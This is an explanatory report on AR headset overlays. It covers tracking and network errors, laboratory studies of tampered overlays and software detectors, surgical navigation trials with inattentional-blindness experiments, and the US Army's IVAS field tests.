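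People took shorter routes when the display was near and cluttered, possibly because they cut closer to obstacles, which would also explain their smaller safety margins. The shorter routes therefore don't necessarily show better navigation. Because the sea was virtual, the experiment shows how displayed material competes with hazards for attention, but not how refocusing between a headset image and real water affects performance.

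None of this gives a reliable figure for eye strain over a working day. The 2025 clutter experiment lasted about 40 minutes, which is much less demanding than an eight-hour shift with a display at the wrong focal distance. No student took the break offered, but the researchers measured speed and errors, not fatigue.

Some of the drawbacks come from the headset itself, and a worker can see overlaid instructions without wearing one. *Cognitive Cost of Using Augmented Reality Displays* compared three ways of giving instructions for a button-pressing procedure: a HoloLens, a Samsung Gear VR (a video headset), and a projector that put the images onto real surfaces. People performed better and had less mental load with the projector, and a narrow field of view could add to the load. Projected instructions appear at the same distance as the work and leave the eyes uncovered. They are better suited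 to work at a fixed bench than to a job that involves walking around an aircraft, and like any display that works by adding light to the scene, they fade in strong light.

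## What happens when a cue is misplaced, late or tampered with?

Even when a recognition model picks the right valve, the headset can circle the wrong one. The circle has to land nearer to the intended valve than to any other, so the registration error must stay below half the distance between neighbouring valves. If the valves are 8 centimetres apart, an error of just over 4 centimetres can point the mechanic to the wrong one. A late cue fails in the same way when its target has moved. In the most direct experiment on late cues, people who followed them without checking got nearly a fifth of their choices wrong at the longest delay, while people who also looked at the target itself made few errors.

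### Where the errors come from

Head tracking can give the wrong orientation or location for the headset, and distance changes how much each error matters. An orientation error of one degree shifts a cue by less than a centimetre on a valve half a metre away, but by about 17 centimetres on an object 10 metres away. A location error of 5 centimetres shifts the cue by about 5 centimetres at either distance. A 5-centimetre shift is enough to make a worker confuse two valves on a bench, but it hardly matters for a lorry across a yard.

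Tracking errors can also build up as the wearer walks. Chinichian and Palm (2026), in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, cite tests of commercial tracking software, including the HoloLens, in an area of about 1,600 square metres. The average position error was about 17 metres over 120-metre test paths, or roughly 14 centimetres for every metre walked. At that rate, an arrow tied to a stored position would be about 1.4 metres off after a 10-metre walk. A headset can correct the error if it recognises the valve again on arrival, but not if it relies on the stored position. Chinichian and Palm warn that an overlay can drift until it hides the hazard it was meant to mark.

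An error in depth may not show until the wearer moves. Suppose the software places a valve 2.5 metres away when it is 2 metres away. From where the mechanic stands, the circle still surrounds the valve because its direction is correct. When the mechanic steps half a metre to the side, the circle appears 10 centimetres away from the valve, possibly around the valve next to it.

The effect of a delay depends on which information is late. If the head-tracking data are late, every cue shifts out of place while the head is turning and returns when it stops. When the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a 50-millisecond delay displaces the cues by 5 degrees. If the target's position arrives late over a network, a marker on a fixed valve stays in the right place, but a tag on a moving person or vehicle trails behind.

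Network delays can be far longer than delays inside the headset. *User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays* (Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommendation that networks for mobile AR keep delay below 10 milliseconds, and measurements of more than 1,500 milliseconds for a round trip through a worldwide industrial cloud system. Another system, which tracked movement over Wi-Fi, lost almost 40% of its data packets even without outside interference.

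If a colleague is walking across a yard at 1.5 to 2 metres a second and their position reaches the headset 750 milliseconds late, the tag meant to float above them appears 1.1 to 1.5 metres behind. For a wearer 10 metres away, that gap spans about 6 to 9 degrees, or two to three times the width of a person.

If a second person follows *s* metres behind at the same speed, *v*, the tag is nearer to the follower than to the person it labels once the delay exceeds *s*/(2*v*). With the follower one metre behind and both walking at 1.5 metres a second, this happens when the delay exceeds a third of a second. At two thirds of a second, the tag is directly above the follower's head.

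### Following a late tag

Furuya and colleagues tested how people cope with such tags. Their 20 participants, aged 21 to 42 and from a university community, each stood in a small room whose four walls showed a desert. Ten pairs of simulated people, one in each pair wearing a red armband and the other a blue one, paced back and forth around them at a distance of 10 metres. An optical see-through headset drew a red diamond above each person with a red armband. Participants turned through a full circle, trying to select everyone on the red team and no one on the blue team as quickly and accurately as they could.

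In the first experiment, the diamonds showed where their owners had been 0, 750 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier. Head tracking worked normally throughout. The researchers also told participants how to use the diamonds, because people who chose for themselves would have differed in how far they trusted them. Everyone used each of four strategies:

- **Tag only:** select the figure closest to the diamond and ignore the armbands.
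- **Tag first:** find a diamond, then look for the red armband beneath it.
- **Armband first:** find a red armband, then check for a diamond.
- **Armband only:** ignore the diamonds.

Errors were concentrated in the tag-only strategy. At 1,500 milliseconds, participants using it missed nearly four of the 20 red figures in each condition and wrongly selected nearly four of the 20 blue ones. Furuya and colleagues report each rate as approaching 10%, because they divide by all 40 figures. Dividing by the 20 figures on which each error was possible gives rates closer to 20%. With the other three strategies, participants averaged less than about one error of each kind.

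Doubling the delay from 750 to 1,500 milliseconds slowed each sweep but did not reliably add errors, probably because the walkers' paths were short. They turned round every 1.5 to 2 metres, so a diamond could never trail by more than that, and a walker who had turned might be heading back towards the late diamond. On a long straight path, the gap would keep growing as the delay increased.

Checking in either order removed most of the errors, but starting from the diamond was faster than starting from the armband. Furuya and colleagues suggest that matching the two is easier from the diamond because a bright, simple shape shows how a target is moving more clearly than a figure in a patterned uniform with swinging arms and legs.

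No strategy was reliably faster than doing the task with the display off, and the armband-first strategy was slower. With the tag-first strategy, participants also selected slightly more blue figures than they did without the display (p = 0.038). The armbands were easy to see, so even a timely tag could add little. The experiment is therefore a better test of the harm from delay than of the usefulness of tags. Tags would be more useful in dust, darkness or a crowd, but also harder for the headset wearer to check.

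### Frozen tags

The same 20 people then did the task with signals that dropped out. During each dropout the diamonds froze in place, and they jumped back to their owners when the signal returned. In one condition the diamonds froze for 250 milliseconds after every 500 milliseconds of normal movement, so they were frozen a third of the time. In the other they froze for 500 milliseconds after every 500, so they were frozen half of the time.

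Both conditions slowed people down compared with an uninterrupted signal, but freezing the diamonds half the time was no worse than freezing them a third of the time, and neither produced more errors. Furuya and colleagues think that people noticed when a diamond froze and waited for it to catch up. The size of the gap fits this explanation. Even in the longer freeze, a diamond fell at most 0.75 to 1 metre behind and was exactly right half the time, whereas a diamond that was 750 milliseconds late was almost never in the right place.

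Participants using the armband-only strategy also selected more blue figures in this experiment than they did with the display off (p = 0.015), although they were told to ignore the diamonds. The jumping diamonds may have distracted them, or some may have used the diamonds anyway. The researchers did not track participants' eyes, so they can't tell which happened. The result may also be due to chance, because they made so many comparisons.

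Participants' ratings of trust in the system fell with each step of delay or dropout. Their ratings of difficulty were less accurate, since they rated the task harder when the diamonds froze, which caused no errors, but not when the diamonds were late, which did cause errors. Participants gave these ratings only after all the trials, and a label had told them before each level of delay or dropout what to expect. Workers whose network slows down get no such label, so they may be slower to change how they use the tags.

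Much shorter delays are harder to study, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *CAESAR* (2026) when they deliberately slowed a training system. Eleven pairs of people searched a virtual five-floor building for hostages, and their actions took up to 62 milliseconds to appear on the display. Teams rescued more hostages on the floors with delays of 25 and 62 milliseconds. The researchers think teams changed their tactics to compensate.

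Practice is a simpler explanation. Every team faced the delays in the same order: 0, 17, 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds from the first floor to the fifth. The average time per rescue on those floors was 56, 62, 37, 40 and 35 seconds, so teams were slower on the first two floors than on the last three. The times follow no clear pattern when arranged by delay. The researchers acknowledge that the order may have had an effect but doubt that it explains everything. The experiment doesn't show that such delays are harmless.

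### Altered labels, hidden objects and false ones

All the faults so far can happen by accident, but someone who gained control of an app on the headset could also cause them on purpose, or change what the overlay means. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, divide such tampering into three kinds by purpose. Replacement changes real information, as when a few added strokes turn a sign for exit 3 into exit 8. Obfuscation covers something the wearer needs to see. The third kind adds false information, such as an arrow pointing left when the emergency room is on the right, and leaves the real scene intact.

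Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the University of Washington studied how people react to manipulated visuals in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023). Their 21 participants, mostly young adults, wore a video pass-through headset and clicked a mouse when a box on a real monitor turned from red to green. In one trial, the headset drew a green box over the red one, and 15 of the 21 clicked. None of them had clicked early in 168 trials in which they wore the headset but it drew nothing. The false box was partly transparent and slightly out of place, so the real one was still visible.

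Even overlays that matched the monitor disrupted people's responses. When the headset drew a red box over a red box, six people clicked too soon. When it drew green over green, 14 responded unusually slowly. People were also slower in trials without an overlay in the same round, where about 39% of clicks were unusually late, compared with 6% before the round began. A false cue can therefore slow people down after it has gone. The researchers used a fixed order of trials and had no condition with a helpful overlay, so some of the slowing may be a reaction to any unexpected object.

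In another test, participants counted red playing cards that appeared in the headset while a message on the monitor told them to raise a hand. The message grew larger and finally flashed, but 13 of the 21 responded only after the cards had gone. Telling people beforehand to stay aware of their surroundings made no visible difference. Ten of the 16 who were told this responded that late, as did three of the five who were not.

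In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a more convincing display, the Apple Vision Pro, and told 26 people that they were evaluating assistance apps. One app helped them tidy a desk but covered a waste bin with virtual flowers so that it looked like a flowerpot. Twenty-two people gave up on throwing away the rubbish. Eleven realised that the flowers were virtual but assumed the whole flowerpot was too, so they never thought to look for a real bin underneath. A tampered overlay could hide an emergency stop button in the same way.

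Another app guided people along a route and placed virtual obstacles on it, including a folding table and a stack of boxes. Twenty-three of the 26 participants walked around at least one, though only three thought an obstacle was real. One participant explained that "it might be hiding something real underneath". The detour was a sensible precaution in a cleared room, but it shows that an attacker can steer people who know an object is virtual. In a yard, a detour might take them into the path of a forklift truck.

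Wang and colleagues ran no condition without tampering. That matters little for the bin and obstacle tests, since few people would overlook a plain bin or walk around empty floor. It matters more for the shopping test, in which false logos and patterns influenced 85 to 88% of people choosing between identical products. The products also had different prices, which may have swayed some choices.

When something odd happened, people first blamed a bug, the app's design or the experiment rather than an attack. Of the 20 people Cheng and colleagues interviewed, 14 also thought at first that the false boxes were glitches, and some thought the boxes were meant to help. Laboratory volunteers have reason to trust the researchers, and workers may trust their employer's software just as much. *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025), a study of people working together remotely with HoloLens 2 headsets,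 found that they were better at recognising tampering that redirected clicks, which resembles attacks on ordinary computers, than tampering that blocked part of the space with virtual material.

We know of no documented case in which someone deliberately manipulated a worker's headset overlay. Cheng and colleagues could point only to precursors that involved no attacker, such as injuries and deaths among people playing the phone game *Pokémon Go*. The rest of the evidence comes from laboratories and from demonstrations, such as the miniature city with manipulated signs described in heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*. But wearers who mistake tampering for a glitch are unlikely to report it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened. For now, accidental faults such as a drifting arrow or a slow network are the more likely danger.

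### Can software detect a bad overlay?

*ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025), one of several detectors built by Gorlatova's group at Duke University, compares the camera's view before and after the headset adds its images. To find hidden objects, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text together) names the most important object in the scene, such as a stop sign. Smaller models then locate that object in every new image. If the overlay covers at least a quarter of the object, the software makes the overlay translucent. On 306 pairs of images, this method was right 92% of the time and took about half a second.

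That speed comes partly from running the large model only when the user asks. A hazard that appears after the last request is not on the list of objects to protect, so an overlay could still hide it.

Judging whether an overlay misleads is slower and less accurate, because the software has to work out what the wearer would believe. ViDDAR was right on 82% of 114 image pairs and took 9.6 seconds. The reported rates imply that it caught 37 of 44 misleading overlays and raised 13 false alarms on the other 70. If only one overlay in a thousand were misleading, those rates would produce about 220 false alarms for each correct warning. Ordinary overlays might set off fewer, because the test set included many near-misses, such as badly aligned virtual plants. A worker would still soon learn to ignore the warnings. Xiu and Gorlatova's later system, which also reads text in the scene, was right on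 89% of 452 video pairs and took about seven seconds.

Those systems need the view without the overlay for comparison. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, tested whether 11 models could detect contradictions from only what the wearer would see. They recorded 312 videos through a headset, and in half of them two virtual items contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text that put the restroom on the right. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 88%, but took 19 seconds per video. The fastest model took four seconds and scored 58%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

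A contradiction is also the easiest kind of tampering to spot. Ten people who reviewed the videos, knowing what to look for, agreed strongly with how the researchers had labelled them. This test would miss a single false label that no other overlay contradicted, however accurate the model was.

Some errors happen too quickly for any of these checks to prevent. In the toy-block experiment with correct cues, wearers took about five seconds to find and choose an object with an arrow. The people who clicked on the false green box did so almost at once. A warning that arrives after seven to 19 seconds is too late for such quick choices, though it could still help a mechanic who has picked up the wrong valve but not yet fitted it.

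## What do studies of surgeons show?

Surgeons who follow a planned path in a headset place spinal screws more accurately than surgeons who work freehand. There is much weaker evidence that they do better than surgeons who see similar guidance on a monitor. In several experiments, people who saw guidance drawn over endoscope images, not in a headset, missed objects that could endanger a patient. Nearly all of this research tests how well an overlay conveys a plan that people made beforehand, and does not test an AI system's judgement about what the surgeon should do.

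### What a surgical overlay shows

To join two vertebrae, a surgeon drives screws through the pedicles, the narrow bridges of bone between the front and back of each vertebra. Nerves run close beside them, so a screw that breaks through a pedicle's wall can cause serious injury. The surgeon can plan each screw's path on a CT scan, and the headset then draws that path where it should lie in the patient. In other operations, the headset may show the outline of a tumour beneath an organ's surface, or the arteries and nerves the surgeon has to avoid.

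AI usually does only part of this work. According to Innolitics's summary of its US clearance, the xvision system, a see-through headset for spinal surgery, uses a deep learning algorithm to pick out the vertebrae in the scan. A separate registration algorithm then aligns the scan with the patient using X-ray images from the operating room, and neither algorithm decides whether the patient needs a screw.

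In its simplest form, registration software takes the known positions of landmarks in the scan, *aᵢ*, and measures the positions of the same landmarks on the patient, *bᵢ*. It then finds the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimise the sum of the squared gaps, Σ|*Raᵢ* + *t* − *bᵢ*|². Even when these gaps are small, the error at the target may not be. If the rotation is wrong by one degree and the target lies 10 centimetres from the landmarks, the planned path appears about 1.7 millimetres out of place.

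Soft organs, unlike bone, change shape between the scan and the operation. Zohaib, Ozgur and colleagues (2026) describe how existing systems for keyhole liver surgery fit a model made from a scan to the surface features visible to the camera, then work out where the tumour lies underneath. They call the fitting step highly challenging. An outline drawn from a poor fit can look as definite as one from a good fit.

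If the AI confused one vertebra with its neighbour, the headset could show a well-placed path in the wrong bone. If the registration slipped, the correct path would appear out of position on the patient. Most studies measure where the screw or instrument ended up, so their results combine these errors with the surgeon's own.

### Screws placed in patients

*Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, published between January 2018 and July 2025, in which surgeons used headset navigation on patients. Twenty-seven were case reports and only two were randomised trials, one of which had ten patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low in 51 studies, low in nine and moderate in one. They did not pool the results in a meta-analysis because the methods differed too much. There has still been some progress,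 since an earlier review, *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* (Birlo, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), found no randomised trials among 91 articles from 2013 to 2020.

The study with the moderate rating, *Augmented Reality Navigation System Enhances the Accuracy of Spinal Surgery Pedicle Screw Placement* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is a trial in Shanghai. It randomly assigned 150 patients to surgery with a HoloLens navigation system or to conventional freehand surgery guided by CT scans. Two surgeons with 10 to 20 years of experience did all the operations. Evaluators who did not know which group each patient was in judged the screws on scans taken afterwards. A screw counted as well placed if it stayed inside the pedicle or broke through its wall by less than 2 millimetres.

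Of the 351 screws in the headset group, 344 (98.0%) were well placed, compared with 319 of 348 (91.7%) in the freehand group. The freehand figure counts four unmeasured screws as failures, and without them it is 92.7%. The difference was larger for screws that broke through the wall by any distance: 51 of 351 with the headset (15%) and 140 of the 344 measured screws without it (41%). The paper's discussion gives 17% and 70.6% because it divides the number of screws that broke through by the number that did not.

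The analysis treated the screws as independent, although most patients received four or six, and screws in one patient share the same anatomy and often the same registration. The reported 95% confidence interval for the gain, 3.0 to 9.8 percentage points, is therefore probably too narrow. If the correlation between screws in the same patient were 0.3, the interval would be about 45% wider but would still exclude zero. The listed affiliations include the company that developed the system, although the researchers declared no conflict of interest.

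Surgeons also placed each screw faster with the headset, averaging 3.5 minutes instead of 6.7, and needed about half as many X-ray checks. But the whole operation took 181 minutes, compared with 170 without the headset. Placing all the screws took 14 minutes less, so the rest of the operation must have taken about 25 minutes longer. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to setting up the equipment.

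The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the headset itself. Surgeons in the headset group had infrared tracking of their instruments and a registered plan, while the freehand group had neither. Ordinary navigation provides both and shows them on a monitor. Nicolai and colleagues cite a series of 1,082 screws placed with such a system, of which 97.1% were acceptable. In the four groups of headset patients they list for comparison, between 90.5% and 100% of screws were acceptable. The patients and surgeons differed, but these figures give little reason to expect a large advantage from moving the guidance into a headset.

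Direct comparisons with robots are no more favourable to headsets. Robot guidance was more accurate in one study that Nicolai and colleagues reviewed, which had 104 headset patients, and there was no reliable difference in another, which had nine. The SPINAV trial, whose protocol El-Hajj, Charalampidis and colleagues (2025) have published, compares AR navigation with both conventional navigation and freehand surgery in patients with spinal deformities. The comparison with conventional navigation is needed to separate the effect of the overlay from that of the navigation, although AR navigation can also run on a monitor instead of a headset.

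The usual grading of screws also misses some errors, because it measures whether a screw stayed inside the bone, not how closely it followed the plan. In a wide pedicle, a screw can stray a long way and still receive the top grade. Most of the patients in Shanghai had surgery on the lowest part of the spine, where pedicles are generally wide, so harder cases may give different results. *Innovative Pedicle Screw Insertion with Mixed Reality Technology Improves Insertion Accuracy in Spinal Surgery* (Obata, Shinohara and colleagues, 2025) examined 361 screws that surgeons had placed in children with scoliosis, using AR together with a conventional navigation system. Twenty-five screws deviated slightly, and three (0.83%) deviated enough to matter clinically. Screws tended to stray more where a twisted vertebra forced the surgeon to drill at a steeper angle.

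### Where surgeons look

The usual argument for surgical headsets is that surgeons no longer have to look away from the patient. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* (Avrumova and Lebl, 2023) cites an experiment by Léger and colleagues in which people did a simple surgical planning task. With AR guidance, they kept their attention on the guidance images 90 to 95% of the time. With conventional navigation, they divided it almost equally between the patient and the monitor. The AR systems in that experiment were mobile and desktop displays, not headsets. An AR image also contains both the patient and the guidance, so time spent looking at the image does not show which of the two a person was examining.

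Wolf, Luchmann and colleagues (2023), in *How different augmented reality visualizations for drilling affect trajectory deviation, visual attention*, measured the gaze of surgeons wearing a headset. Four expert surgeons and ten residents drilled holes for pedicle screws in plastic spines covered with modelling clay. Each drilled ten holes with standard navigation on an external screen and five with each of five visualizations in a HoloLens 2. The researchers then put a metal pin into each hole and measured the angle between the actual and planned drill paths.

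| Display | What it showed | Position | Deviation compared with the external screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cross | A cross that moved off centre as the drill tilted | Beside the entry point | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| Virtual twin | A 3D vertebra with the planned and current paths | Beside the entry point | Smaller (p < 0.05) |
| Sectional views | The two scan slices from the external screen | Beside the entry point | No reliable difference |
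| 3D overlay | The same 3D vertebra as the virtual twin | Over the real vertebra | No reliable difference |
| Peripheral rings | Ring segments that showed the direction of the error | Around the entry point | No reliable difference |

Across all the displays, 73% of the measured holes were within 2 degrees of the plan and 93% within 3 degrees. A 2-degree error moves the drill tip by 1.4 millimetres over 40 millimetres of drilling. The experiment did not test whether participants started drilling at the right point.

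The sectional views are the clearest test of whether a display's position matters, because they put much the same information into the headset that the external screen showed. They did not reliably improve accuracy. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a display's distance affected accuracy, but the two displays that outperformed the screen also changed what the participant saw. The simplest display, the target cross, did best. The rings showed the same kind of information but disappeared once the error fell below 2 degrees, so they could not help participants reduce it further.

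Overlaying the virtual vertebra on the real one was less accurate than using the target cross. Participants also found it the most distracting display because it hid the tool tip and the entry point. This is the clutter problem again, with the overlay hiding the spot where the surgeon is about to drill.

The gaze results only partly support the argument for headsets. With the three displays that sat beside the entry point, participants kept their heads turned towards the patient but mostly watched the graphics. While the drill was within 3 degrees of the planned angle, they looked at the entry point only about 20% of the time and at the display 75 to 78% of the time. The researchers could not measure this for the 3D overlay or the rings, which surrounded or covered the entry point. Their suggestion that the rings draw attention to the place of drilling therefore rests on the rings' position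 and participants' comments.

Wolf and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between experts and residents, and suggest that guidance evens out their performance. Four experts are too few to establish that. Nobody drilled without guidance, so the experiment also can't show whether the experts would otherwise have been more accurate.

*Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) reports a simulator trial with no registration error. Thirty-six experienced surgeons performed a simulated keyhole removal of the gallbladder and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups for three more operations. One group had a perfectly aligned overlay, another had unaligned guidance beside the surgical view, and the third had no guidance. Both kinds of guidance reduced perforations and serious complications. But surgeons with the overlay had more of both than those with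 guidance beside the view, found their guidance more distracting and took longer over a critical stage of the dissection. Although the simulator has no headset, so the trial compares ways of arranging an image, it does show that better registration alone would not solve the problem.

In real operations, surgeons may wear a headset only for the steps where it helps. In *Augmented reality in the operating room* (Dennler, Bauer and colleagues, 2021), 13 orthopaedic surgeons wore a HoloLens during 25 operations. The headset showed a model of the patient's bones that the surgeon could turn and move, but it did not show a path aligned with the body. No surgeon wore it throughout an operation, and in 23 of the 25 they wore it for less than an hour. In three operations they took it off early because it impaired their sight. They rated their overall satisfaction at 78 out of 100, but they were volunteers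 and may have been keener on the technology than their colleagues.

### What surgeons miss

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013), as described in Hults and colleagues' review of inattentional blindness in medicine. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, to a target in a cadaver model. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture, and the other 15 also saw the outlines of internal structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. None of them knew that the model contained a loose screw and a dangerous complication, an optic nerve that hung into the sinus.

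The overlay group reached the target more accurately, but only one of its 15 people noticed either problem, and that person saw the screw. In the other group, 12 of the 17 noticed at least one. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

The first experiment does not establish that drawing the guidance over the view caused the misses, because the other group had no guidance at all. Dixon and colleagues' next experiment gave the same navigation information to 50 surgeons and residents. Half saw it laid over the endoscope picture and half saw it on a second monitor. Eight of 25 noticed the screw with the overlay, compared with 15 of 25 with the second monitor. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference is only suggestive. Almost nobody in either group saw the displaced nerve. The overlay group did not navigate any better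 this time, which suggests that its advantage in the first experiment came from having the information and not from where it was displayed.

An experiment by Marcus and colleagues had a similar result. Fifty medical students and junior doctors used a probe to look for a bulging artery in a model head, where the researchers had left a surgical clip. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of the ten with guidance on a separate screen and ten of the 30 with one of three kinds of overlay. Every kind of guidance made people faster and more precise but also more likely to miss the clip. With ten people in each group, the small difference between the separate screen and the overlays could easily be due to chance.

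Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no effect of an overlay on whether people noticed objects in a surgical video. They showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation in which a swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture near the centre. Some saw the video with a solid or wireframe overlay, and others saw it without one. About half had to count the movements of two instruments, and the rest only watched. Of those who counted, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who only watched. The table compares the four experiments.

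| Experiment | Unmarked object | Noticed with overlay | Noticed with guidance on a separate screen | Noticed with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw | 1 of 15 | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| | Displaced nerve | 0 of 15 | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| Dixon and colleagues, follow-up | Screw | 8 of 25 | 15 of 25 | not tested |
| | Displaced nerve | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | not tested |
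| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 10 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab | 12 of 49 | not tested | 7 of 24 |
| | Suture | 44 of 49 | not tested | 22 of 24 |

The experiments are easier to reconcile if surgeons miss things mainly because of the work of following guidance. Surgeons who steer an instrument towards a displayed target have to keep comparing the two, which takes attention whether the target is on the same screen or the next one. The surgeons who watched a video had nothing to steer, so the overlay gave them no extra work. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people in the earlier experiments also had to manage the tracking equipment. If the work of following guidance is the main cause, most of the misses would happen whether the guidance was on a monitor or in a headset.

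All four studies added guidance to endoscope images or surgical video, rather than to a direct view of the patient through a headset. So did a smaller experiment, *Enhanced Surgeons* (Davis, Yoo and colleagues, 2023). Twelve volunteers, mostly biomedical engineering students, removed a marble "tumour" from a model liver while watching a monitor, and only one noticed a plastic spider in the scene. Everyone had an overlay, so the result shows how much beginners can miss but not whether the overlay caused them to miss it.

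The difference in equipment could help or hinder surgeons who wear headsets. In keyhole surgery, the camera picture is the surgeon's only view inside the body, so an overlay competes directly with everything else in it. A surgeon in a see-through headset also has a natural view around the edges of the display, but bright operating lights weaken the headset's images, which are in focus much farther away than the wound.

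Hults and colleagues doubt that all these experiments measured inattentional blindness, partly because only the first unexpected object a person notices can test for it. Dixon and colleagues' two experiments and the video experiment each contained two hidden objects, and the published results do not show which one each person noticed first. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something.

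The 2013 figures show no sign that finding one object led people to the other. Of the 17 people without an overlay, seven saw the screw, seven saw the nerve and 12 saw at least one, so two saw both. If the two discoveries were unrelated, about three people would have seen both. This is a rough check, and with so few people it could miss a modest effect.

How the researchers asked about the objects is a bigger difficulty. Dixon and colleagues asked each person four questions, ranging from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 answered yes to the general question, but eight said they had seen the screw when asked about it. The published account does not make clear which answer the researchers used as the main measure. A specific question can remind people of something they saw but did not think worth mentioning, or lead them to say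 they saw something they did not. Marcus and colleagues report only that they prompted people. These gaps make the exact rates uncertain, but they affect all the groups in an experiment, so they are unlikely to explain why one group noticed so much less than another.

Surgeons and trainees noticed the objects at similar rates in both of Dixon and colleagues' experiments, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of experience.

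### Harm to patients and the untested AI advice

Clinical studies have not yet shown whether these laboratory misses also occur during surgery on patients. In the Shanghai trial, 32.0% of patients in the headset group and 26.7% in the freehand group had complications during two months of follow-up, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The complications included fever, constipation and insomnia, and Ma and colleagues judged them unrelated to the device. No patient needed another operation. But even if the true rate of a serious event were 4%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of none occurring in a group of 75 patients. The trial recorded where the screws went, but not whether surgeons overlooked anything while following the path.

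Reports to regulators can reveal rarer events. *Reported events associated with spine robots* analysed 265 reports in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Of these, 163 involved misplaced screws, including 25 cases that required a return to the operating room and 14 that involved nerve injury. In another 58 reports, someone noticed the system's imprecision before a screw went in. Robots and headsets both guide screws along a path registered to a scan, so headsets could fail in similar ways, although a surgeon who holds the drill may feel that something is wrong. Such reports don't show how many operations went well, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

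We know of no similar analysis for headsets. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists orthopaedic AR devices as a separate category, which would make one possible.

We also know of no trial that showed surgeons both correct and incorrect AI advice in a headset and measured how often they followed each. Researchers could do this safely with plastic spines. Some displayed paths would pass through a pedicle wall or lead into the wrong vertebra, and the researchers would record whether surgeons stopped, corrected the path or drilled along it. A second set of errors could shift a correct path by a few millimetres, to separate the effects of bad advice from those of bad registration.

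Surgeons might catch more wrong advice than the students who followed wrong arrows to toy blocks, because they know the anatomy, can feel the bone through the instrument and can take an X-ray. The clearance summary for xvision also warns surgeons not to rely on the virtual display alone for exact positions and to check it against the navigation data shown with it. That check can reveal a badly drawn image, but if the image and the data come from the same registration, an error in the registration will make both wrong.

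Surgeons in the study by Dennler and colleagues saw the greatest potential for headsets in deformity correction, repeat operations and tumour removal. The usual landmarks are often missing or hard to recognise in these operations, so surgeons have less to help them check the displayed path independently.

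## What have trials with soldiers and industrial workers shown?

An infantry company did better on its practice missions with its existing equipment than with the US Army's AR headset, and nearly 10,000 of those headsets are going into storage. In industrial trials, by contrast, workers who assemble or maintain equipment are generally faster and make fewer errors with AR guidance than with paper or an ordinary screen, though most of the studies were small and short. Little of this research tests AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The soldiers mostly saw maps and camera images, and industrial systems mostly show procedures that experts prepared in advance.

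### What the Army's headset displayed

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) began as a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens. The Army developed several versions between 2018 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

The see-through display in IVAS showed a compass, a digital map and pictures from thermal and low-light cameras. A wireless link called rapid target acquisition sent the view through the rifle's sight to the headset, so a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the rifle. These functions help a soldier navigate, see in the dark and aim, but they don't identify targets, so most of IVAS was not a decision aid.

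The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) observed an early trial at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in October and November 2019. Soldiers and marines wore commercial HoloLens 2 headsets with extra sensors, a radio and GPS. In daylight they reported moving faster along planned routes because they no longer had to work out their position and direction. When a group of 49 practised ambushes and attacks, the headset helped them keep formation and detect opponents who would otherwise have stayed hidden. The headset was least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy.

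Soldiers on a static range detected and engaged targets quickly using the headset's link to the rifle. But the headset sometimes narrowed their view, and the shock of firing sometimes blanked or froze the screen. In surveys, soldiers gave the headset low scores for shooting and land navigation. DOT&E attributes these scores to problems with the rifle link, the night sensors and GPS accuracy.

Opinions also depended on what equipment soldiers already had. Conventional troops and marines were generally favourable. Special Forces and Army Rangers liked the functions for translating text and identifying persons of interest, but thought most of the others no better than their own thermal, low-light and GPS equipment. DOT&E based its assessment on observations, focus groups, surveys and success rates in particular tasks, so the faster movement was the soldiers' impression, not a timed result.

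### One company, with and without the headset

The best test took place in June 2022 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with a purpose-built headset called IVAS 1.0. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes three 72-hour missions by an infantry company, two with the headset and one with its current equipment. The soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges with each set of equipment, by day and by night.

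The company was more successful with its current equipment than with the headset. Pairs of soldiers moving and firing together on a range also hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the headset. DOT&E's annual report gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

Three missions provide little evidence. Suppose each mission either succeeded or failed, and the company failed both with the headset and succeeded in the one with its own equipment. Even if the equipment made no difference, the single success would have a one-in-three chance of coming in that mission. The shooting results are better evidence because they come from many shots.

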